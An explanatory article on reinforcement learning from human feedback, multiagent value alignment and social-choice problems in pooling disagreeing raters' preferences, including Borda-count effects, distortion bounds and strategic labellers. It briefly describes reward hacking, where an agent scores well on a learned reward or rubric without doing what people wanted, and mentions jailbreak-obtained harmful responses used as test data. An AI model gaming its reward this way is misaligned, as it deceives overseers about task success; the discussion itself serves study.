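# Learning human values and preferences in multiagent systems, and how it differs from aligning a single model

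## The standard recipe for one model and what changes with several agents

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score a programmer wrote. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers designed RLHF for one model and one score. Many AI systems are now multiagent systems, in which several programs act in the same environment, and most AI systems serve more than one person. Researchers who study how multiagent systems can learn human values are trying to find out how much of RLHF still works there and what has to replace the rest.

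In this field, an *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal. It may be a robot, a game player or a language model assigned a role. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A *trajectory* is the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took during one run.

### Learning one reward from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Someone has to define that reward, and in a video game they can use the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write that function.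 A rough substitute is risky because an agent can often score well on it without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. But almost anyone can watch two attempts at scrambling an egg and say which was better.

The recipe begins by collecting such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and showed them pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, which excluded the pair from the data. Each judgment took three to five seconds. A recorded judgment is called a preference label. For a language model, the pair consists of two answers to the same prompt.

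Next comes the reward model, a function r that gives every trajectory or answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in this form, for two options x and y:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If x scores one point higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%; at two points it is 88%, and at three points 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, a training algorithm adjusts r to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula.

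The formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A score gap also doesn't show who gave which label. If 60 out of 100 labels favour x, the fitted gap is about 0.41, whether 100 people each leaned slightly towards x or 60 firmly wanted x and 40 firmly wanted y. The formula treats disagreement as noise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better.

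Finally the policy trains on the learned reward. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and shubhamg, in *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's notes on a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives this as the standard objective. In symbols, the policy maximises

average of r(x) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often and whose scores are one point apart. With β at 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time; at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at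 0.1 it is practically 100%.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have compared. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model learns to predict comparisons but is used to train an agent, and the agent may turn out worse than the quality of those predictions would suggest. As a different safeguard, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

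Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two groups that independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The 2017 work scaled it up to deep neural networks. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human time. The term RLHF became common later, with language models.

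Current training keeps these methods and adds other sources of reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field grew from the core methods of RLHF into post-training, a broader set of techniques that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text. According to shubhamg's notes, the 2022 recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 100,000 preference pairs for the reward model and about 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. For the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, the notes list about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Developers call rewards from such checks verifiable rewards and use them mostly for mathematics and code.

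*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the judgments into one score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents a method that trains on fully and partly checkable tasks in a single loop. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the rubric gives each response a score, and training favours the responses that score above the rest of their group.

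A rubric is still a proxy for what people want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A stronger verifier did not remove the disagreement. People now exercise part of their judgement by writing criteria and choosing judges instead of labelling answers, but training still optimises a single policy against a single scalar reward.

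### Value alignment as agents researchers use the term

Researchers on autonomous agents use "value alignment" to mean more than fitting preference labels well. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) define it as the requirement that AI systems, including distributed ones, decide and behave in line with ethical principles and human values. They consider open systems in which software agents interact, typically on behalf of humans, and try to reach agreements that every side can accept. Alignment in such a system can concern how a single agent decides, which rules the system adopts, or how to combine the priorities of people who weigh their values differently.

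The rules are the part that differs most from RLHF. Suppose a hospital runs several delivery robots and adopts a norm, or rule of conduct for the whole group, that robots stop for any patient on a trolley. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) offers a way to assess such a norm. One applies it to a model of the world, works out which transitions between states it changes, and checks whether the new transitions lead to states that rank higher under a given value. The trolley norm would presumably do well on patient safety and less well on delivery speed. If so, adopting it would make the system safer for patients without anyone collecting labels or refitting a reward.

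McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers use *values*, *goals* and *preferences* interchangeably. They propose a distinction in which values are the most general, goals are the form that values take in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among options or outcomes. In the hospital, safety is a value, keeping the corridors clear is a goal, and favouring a robot that waits over one that squeezes past is a preference. A preference label records only the preference, which could come from a concern for safety, quiet or the paintwork. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly object that the rewards systems learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. Their method therefore tries to learn both what each value means in a given domain and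 how much weight each agent gives it.

McKinlay and colleagues also separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow certain values from the normative problem of choosing those values, and they found comparatively little work on the normative problem. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and agents, which has to express abstract values in varied contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition is perhaps too broad to test a system against, but the field has no agreed alternative. The review found many shallow definitions, some papers with no definition, and one definition, based on preferences over norms, that seemed to the reviewers far removed from the rest. The breadth of their own definition still distinguishes it from RLHF, which starts after somebody has decided whose comparisons to collect and what to do with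 them.

### From a decision process to a game

The mathematical setting of RLHF is the Markov decision process. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. RLHF replaces the reward function with comparisons of trajectories.

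A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov games to extend preference learning to groups of agents. At each step, all the agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their combined actions determine the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward.

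| | Markov decision process | Markov game |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | one agent | several agents, simultaneously |
| What the next state depends on | the current state and the agent's action | the current state and everyone's actions |
| Reward | one function | one function for each agent |
| What training looks for | the policy with the highest expected total reward | a joint policy (one policy per agent) in equilibrium |

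Suppose two of the hospital's robots, A and B, are at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one. The state is the pair of positions, and each robot can advance or wait. If only A learns, B is part of the environment, and each policy for A has a definite value, which is the total reward it earns on average. If both learn, the value of A's policy depends on B's policy. For example, waiting makes sense for A if B advances, but it wastes time if B also waits. We can't say which policy is best for A until B's policy is fixed, and B's policy may change because A's did.

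Game theory's usual replacement for "best" is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma shows how little this guarantees. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and receive the following payoffs, with A's listed before B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

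If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B's position is identical. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off at 3, 3. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. (Zhang and colleagues add up such possible gains over all agents and call the sum the Nash gap; it is 4 at mutual cooperation and 0 at mutual defection.)

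Suppose the payoffs represent what two people want, with one agent acting for each person. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, every pair of joint trajectories has one preference label per agent, and each agent's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that agent's own reward. When mutual cooperation is compared with A defecting while B cooperates, A's labels favour the defection 88% of the time, because A's payoff is two points higher (5 rather than 3). B's labels favour mutual cooperation 95% of the time, because B's payoff is three points higher (3 rather than 0). A reward model for each agent could fit these labels perfectly, and two agents that each maximised their own reward would still both defect and get 1 each. More labels would not help, because this outcome results from the game's payoffs and not from errors in the reward estimates.

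A designer could change the game by giving both agents the sum of the two rewards. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating would then be worth 6 and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating would be worth 5 and defecting 2, so both agents would cooperate. But adding the rewards assumes that one point means the same to both people, which their separate comparisons do not establish, and that both accept the total as the thing to maximise. Cooperation can also become an equilibrium without changing the rewards if the same agents meet repeatedly with no known last round, because each can punish a defection later, provided they care enough about the future. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, and the agents may learn either one.

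### Where the research appears

The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), which its organisers call the largest in the field, is a main venue for this work. MyHuiban's *AAMAS 2025*, a conference directory's copy of that year's call for papers, lists "Learning for value alignment and RLHF" as one of fifteen topics under Learning and Adaptation. For 2026 the organisers created a new area, Generative and Agentic AI, and the call on AAMAS's *Main Track* page splits that topic into "Learning for value alignment" and "Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)". The split fits the distinction that agents researchers draw between value alignment as the wider aim and RLHF as one technique for pursuing it, though the organisers give no reason in the call. ISPR's *Call* (2026), a repost of the announcement for the 2027 conference, still lists the new area.

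According to AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), the organisers added the area to recognise the attention that language models had brought to autonomous agents. It received 191 submissions, and the programme committee accepted 18% of them as full papers, or 31% counting extended abstracts. Across the conference, the committee accepted 338 of 1,359 submissions as full papers, about a quarter. The area has eleven topics, including agent workflows, safety verification, instruction following and the evaluation of language models, and the chairs give no breakdown by topic, so these figures do not measure research on RLHF. They also do not show growth from the previous year, because AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025) reports 278 submissions for the whole of Learning and Adaptation, which then included RLHF and every other kind of machine learning.

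Related work also appears elsewhere in the programme. The 2025 call listed "Preference Aggregation and Value Alignment" under game theory, and the 2026 call listed "Values and preferences" under norms and ethics. In *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*, Holliday (2024) invited papers to a workshop on social choice, the theory of collective decisions, at the 2025 conference. Its topics included reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback. Other contributions deal with reward learning in general. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper in the conference's track for visionary ideas, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) proposed that developers learn a reward separately from the policy, so that people can inspect, edit and reuse it.

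### Seven assumptions of the single-model recipe

The standard recipe can often rely on unstated assumptions when there is one learner and a cooperative panel of raters. With several agents, or several people with a stake in the result, those assumptions have to be made explicit.

1. *Preferences can be pooled.* Labels from different people go into one dataset, on the assumption that a single reward function can represent them all.
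2. *Feedback is sincere.* The recipe allows for raters who make random mistakes, but has no place for a rater who misreports a preference in order to steer the outcome.
3. *The human is outside the system.* Christiano and colleagues let the human take part only by stating preferences, so the person neither acts in the environment nor learns from the agent.
4. *One number stands for all values.* Safety, speed, fairness and whatever else people care about must end up in the same scalar, which settles every trade-off between them without showing how.
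5. *One policy earns all the credit.* When a rater prefers one trajectory to another, the only behaviour to reward or correct is that of the single agent that produced it.
6. *The goal is a best policy.* Training aims at the highest expected reward in an environment that does not adapt in response.
7. *Behaviour alone predicts behaviour in a group.* A developer who has tested a model by itself expects it to act in much the same way among other agents.

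## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Standard RLHF puts everyone's labels into one dataset and fits a single reward to them. When people disagree, no single reward can match all of their preferences, so the fitting procedure determines whose preferences prevail. It therefore acts as a social choice rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one ranking or decision. Election rules are chosen deliberately, but the rule in RLHF results from the fitting formula and the pairs that developers happen to show people.

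### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. They proved that, with hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three options, Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

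Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a prompt, and 55 rank A over B over C while 45 rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and all 100 raters prefer B to C. If an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A gets 110 points (55 × 2), B gets 145 (55 × 1 + 45 × 2) and C gets 45. The fitted reward ranks the answers in the same order as these points, so it puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

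A short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), shows why. The best-fitting scores make each option's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate, but the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. In the example, the fit scores B about 0.53 points above A and 1.52 points above C, which gives these predictions:

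| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 55% of its comparisons on average in both columns, and B wins 72.5%. No set of scores can reproduce all three of the raters' percentages. If A scored above B, A's lead over C would be larger than B's, yet raters choose B over C more often than they choose A over C. Training then magnifies the error. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1, the trained model answers B more than 99% of the time.

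There are arguments for both answers. A is the majority's first choice and beats every rival one on one, which makes it a Condorcet winner. A would also have won without C, and it seems odd that adding C, which everyone likes less than B, makes A lose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select Condorcet winners among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count. In B's favour, nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda count rewards breadth of acceptability, and its critics reply that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

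The rankings alone can't show which option is better on average because they don't record how much anyone cares. If the 55 would barely notice getting B instead of A, B is better on average. If they would mind a great deal and the 45 are nearly indifferent, A is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is a small convenience for most users and a serious loss for the few who need the money. Borda count agrees with average benefit when disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every option, but here the disagreement depends on income.

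The outcome also depends on seemingly technical choices, such as how developers sample the answers to be compared. If they sample both answers in each pair from a language model, B comes first in the example when C makes up more than a tenth of the samples, and A comes first when C makes up less. Extra paraphrases of C would therefore help B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that Borda count is very sensitive to such near-duplicates, or clones, and that chatbots may often produce them. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone then has to decide how to measure similarity.

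Many developers also reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward. According to the same survey, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner to A.

### Axioms that a fitted reward breaks

Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, properties that a reasonable rule ought to have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward fitting against two:

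- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one option to another, the final ranking does too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the rule returns that ranking.

In the example, the second axiom requires the order A, B, C. The standard fit returns B, A, C, which violates the axiom even though the reward model could give any option any score. The fit still satisfies Pareto optimality because it ranks B above C.

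Ge and colleagues show that even this minimal guarantee can fail when the reward is linear. Every rater can prefer one answer while the best-fitting reward scores the other higher. A linear reward describes each answer by a list of numbers, its features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. Developers get such a reward when they freeze a language model and train only a final scoring layer on top of it. The paper's theorem covers the Bradley-Terry fit and essentially every other fit with a convex loss, the kind of error measure that is easiest to minimise. The failure can occur even if every rater supplies a complete ranking and each rater's own preferences are linear in the same features.

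*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler explanation of how this happens. When raters disagree about a pair of answers, a large score gap between them increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. The fit puts most of this limited weight on directions in which answers differ a lot or in which there are many comparisons. Two answers that differ only slightly, in some other direction, have little influence on the weights and can end up in the wrong order even when all raters agree on the order.

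More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They show that it holds for linear rewards in an idealised dataset whose comparisons have equal length and cover all directions of the feature space evenly, although majority consistency can fail even there. Their result suggests that developers could help reward models respect unanimous preferences by choosing which pairs people compare, without changing the training method.

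These theorems prove that failures can occur, but they don't show how common they are. The counterexample of Ge and colleagues relies on pairs of almost identical answers, where a wrong order may do little harm. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, as in constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against them. If the axiom is violated there, an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward.

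Ge and colleagues first try fitting the reward to the majority's verdict on each pair of options instead. This guarantees majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule relying only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. It discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no linear reward can produce. Among the options that come first in the remaining rankings, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example, it returns A, B, C. The rule satisfies both axioms and can run in a reasonable time, but it needs the majority's verdict on every pair, which developers would have to estimate from sparse labels.

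Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the two axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit, on both synthetic and real preference data. How to run it efficiently with many options is still an open question.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

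Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much worse off users can be under a trained policy than under the best possible one, which axioms don't measure. They assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, representing how much the user values it. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half.

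Their model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each user separately, with the difference between the user's two utilities multiplied by k, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. If each user gives one comparison, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

however many users there are. This comes to 1.08 at k = 1, where a user with the strongest possible preference still picks the worse answer 27% of the time. At k = 5, where that happens less than 1% of the time, it is 2.53.

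The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. For example, with k = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The majority is nearly indifferent, so it votes against A only slightly more often than for it. This small margin across many users cancels the minority's few reliable votes for A, and every comparison comes out at 50–50. A's average utility is about 0.025, roughly two and a half times that of any other answer, but the labels don't distinguish it from the others. With many answers to choose from, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

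RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the policy can move freely, its distortion for large k is at least about k, twice the minimum, and grows no faster than k². If there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Fitting the reward then makes that answer's score accurate at the expense of the others, and the policy has to choose among those others using unreliable scores. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies and needs no fitted reward, achieves the minimum in both settings.

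All these figures are worst cases, so a developer can't use them to tell how much a particular chatbot loses. They also depend on the assumption that one person's utility of 0.5 means the same as another's.

### Three remedies

Some researchers model the disagreement between raters instead of looking for a better single reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy for whichever group of raters is worst off. To find the groups, it starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best fits their labels, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each training step then updates the policy to favour the group with the lowest expected reward. Other researchers group people by their value systems.

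MaxMin-RLHF tests its method on raters simulated by GPT-4, which was instructed to prefer different styles of answer. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, which is below chance. A policy trained on that reward model beat the base model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority did worse under the single reward model by more than that.

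If the method were applied to the 100 raters, with Borda points as rewards and no penalty for moving, the policy would answer A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, and both groups would average 1.33 points. The policy would be the same if the groups numbered 99 and 1, so a very small group can have as much influence as everyone else together. Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing score levels across groups, but Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only as differences within a group. Somebody has to decide where zero lies for each group, because the labels don't determine it.

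A second remedy is to serve each group separately. The 55 would get A and the 45 would get B, so everyone would have their first choice. But people belong to several groups at once, such as those defined by age or profession, and can't receive a different policy for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this by learning one policy whose answers depend on a user's group memberships, rather than fitting a reward for each group. With enough data, their method achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, using one comparison per user. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

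Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings both to simulate comparisons and to measure the result. The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone from pooled preferences. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning served that group worse than random choice did. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Both tests used a short list of fixed options, so they are much simpler than training a chatbot.

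Separate policies don't work when people have to share the result. If hospital staff disagree about whether robots should stop for a trolley, the robots can't both stop and keep moving. Even where separate policies are possible, Conitzer and colleagues warn that they may divide people unnecessarily and that several AI systems with different goals may conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that a model fitted to each user may reinforce the views that user already holds.

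The remaining approach keeps one reward model but has it predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model that information. In one version of the model, the answers themselves accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores on either half alone, but 53% on the combined data. This drop suggests that something unrecorded was affecting the labels.

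They then scored each answer near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. With the cautious scoring, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. The same model without the cautious scoring rated the harmful response higher in 32% of pairs, so the improvement came from the caution and not from estimating a distribution. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these scores.

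For the 100 raters, a cautious score would favour B, because 45 of them put A last. Unlike the other two remedies, this one requires no groups. It also doesn't identify who objects, because the model treats each answer's distribution as independent, so it doesn't capture that the people who like A least like B most.

### The case for social choice, and the objections

Conitzer and colleagues argue that since RLHF already combines preferences, developers should do it deliberately, drawing on a field where researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

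In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, and the rule combines its predictions for a representative sample of the population. For the 100 raters, a developer would have to choose between Borda, which selects B, and Copeland, which selects A, and could be asked to defend the choice.

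Social choice theory can't settle that choice. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He showed that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the second condition, which is why C could determine whether A or B ranked higher. Every usable rule has some such defect, and the theory shows which defect each rule has.

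Developers must also decide who counts as a voter. They have typically recruited raters through crowdwork and freelancing platforms, but the people their systems affect are far more numerous and varied. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting those affected elect representatives, and note that small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. It is also unclear whether every voter should count equally, as in a democratic election, or whether experienced raters should count for more. A voting rule takes the voters and their weights as given, so these have to be chosen separately, which seems to me harder than choosing the rule.

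The analogy with elections is also imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes as labels come in. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites this point from the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. Guarantees about a ranking of three answers do not automatically extend to answers that nobody has compared.

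Finally, comparisons may contain too little information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not, in general, reveal which option has the highest average utility. With one comparison per person, weak and strong preferences can produce identical labels. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater are enough, under certain conditions, to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is. Developers would then have to record which labels came from the same person, which pooling the data does not require. The time a rater takes to decide may also give some indication of how strongly they feel. Asking people directly how much they care would be simpler, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate.

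## Feedback from people who try to influence the result

Labellers who care how the trained model behaves may give wrong labels on purpose, but the standard recipe treats wrong labels as accidents. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 55 put A first, but Borda count picks B by 145 points to 110. If 36 of the 55 falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 109 points and their favourite, A, wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that collecting labels is a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when people act in their own interest.

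A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. This differs from robustness to random error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as more labels are collected, but a strategic labeller misreports in the same direction every time, so more labels from that person make the false preference look more certain.

Strategyproofness also differs from robustness to hostile tampering. Researchers who study tampering typically assume that an attacker can change some fraction of the data at will, and they try to limit the damage. A strategyproof rule removes the motive to lie for people who want a better outcome for themselves, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to ruin the model. A rule that limits the damage from any lie may still let people gain slightly by lying.

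### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose three hospital staff members choose how cautiously the hospital's robots drive, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and each prefers settings closer to their own ideal. If the hospital uses the mean and everyone reports truthfully, the setting is 0.4. The person who wants 0.7 can raise it to 0.5 by reporting 1.0. If the hospital uses the median, or middle report, the setting stays at 0.4 and exaggerating gains nothing. That person could change the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would move the setting further from 0.7.

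Under the mean, the others can respond. If the person who wants 0.1 reports 0 and the person who wants 0.4 reports 0.2, the mean returns to 0.4 and nobody gains by changing their report alone, but the reports (0, 0.2 and 1) no longer show what anyone wants. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe a general pattern in which, when everyone's ideal differs, at most one person reports anything but an extreme in equilibrium. The median avoids this by ignoring how far the other reports are from the middle one, so it would still be 0.4 if the third person really did want 1.0.

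Strategyproof rules of this kind are rare. The main result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

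The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the staff's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each person has an ideal setting and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Nobody who wants 0.7 would rank 0.1 above 0.4, so the theorem's condition that people may hold any ranking isn't met. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between only two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof.

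Answers from a language model can rarely be ordered on one scale, and taking a median on several scales at once can fail. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, three people divide a budget among three projects. Each wants to split the money equally between a different pair of projects. The median for every project is then half the budget, which adds up to 150%. Scaling the amounts down makes them fit the budget, but in general it gives people a reason to misreport again.

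### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to reward learning. In its model, k labellers each judge n pairs that the developer fixed in advance. Each labeller's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeller picks false weights and labels every pair as if those weights were real. The labeller wants the final policy to do well on their own true reward, while the developer wants the highest average reward across labellers.

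In an everyday version of one of their examples, a labeller named Ana values only clarity and another named Ben values only detail. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on detail. Ana pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes clarity.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are truthful | 1 | 0.75 |
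| Reward that Ana's false labels imply | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ana's false labels | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie switches the policy from a to b, so Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because that method favours whoever appears worst off, and a labeller can pretend to be badly off.

A single labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 0.1 and care about nothing else, while an eleventh cares only about humour. Answer a is almost perfectly accurate. Answer b is inaccurate and has a trace of humour, worth 0.01, but it scores very highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to give that feature a weight of 1, this equals the combined weight of the other ten and can change the choice from a to b. The eleventh labeller's reward rises from 0 to 0.01, and the other ten lose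 all of theirs. This is a worst case, since it needs one labeller who can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

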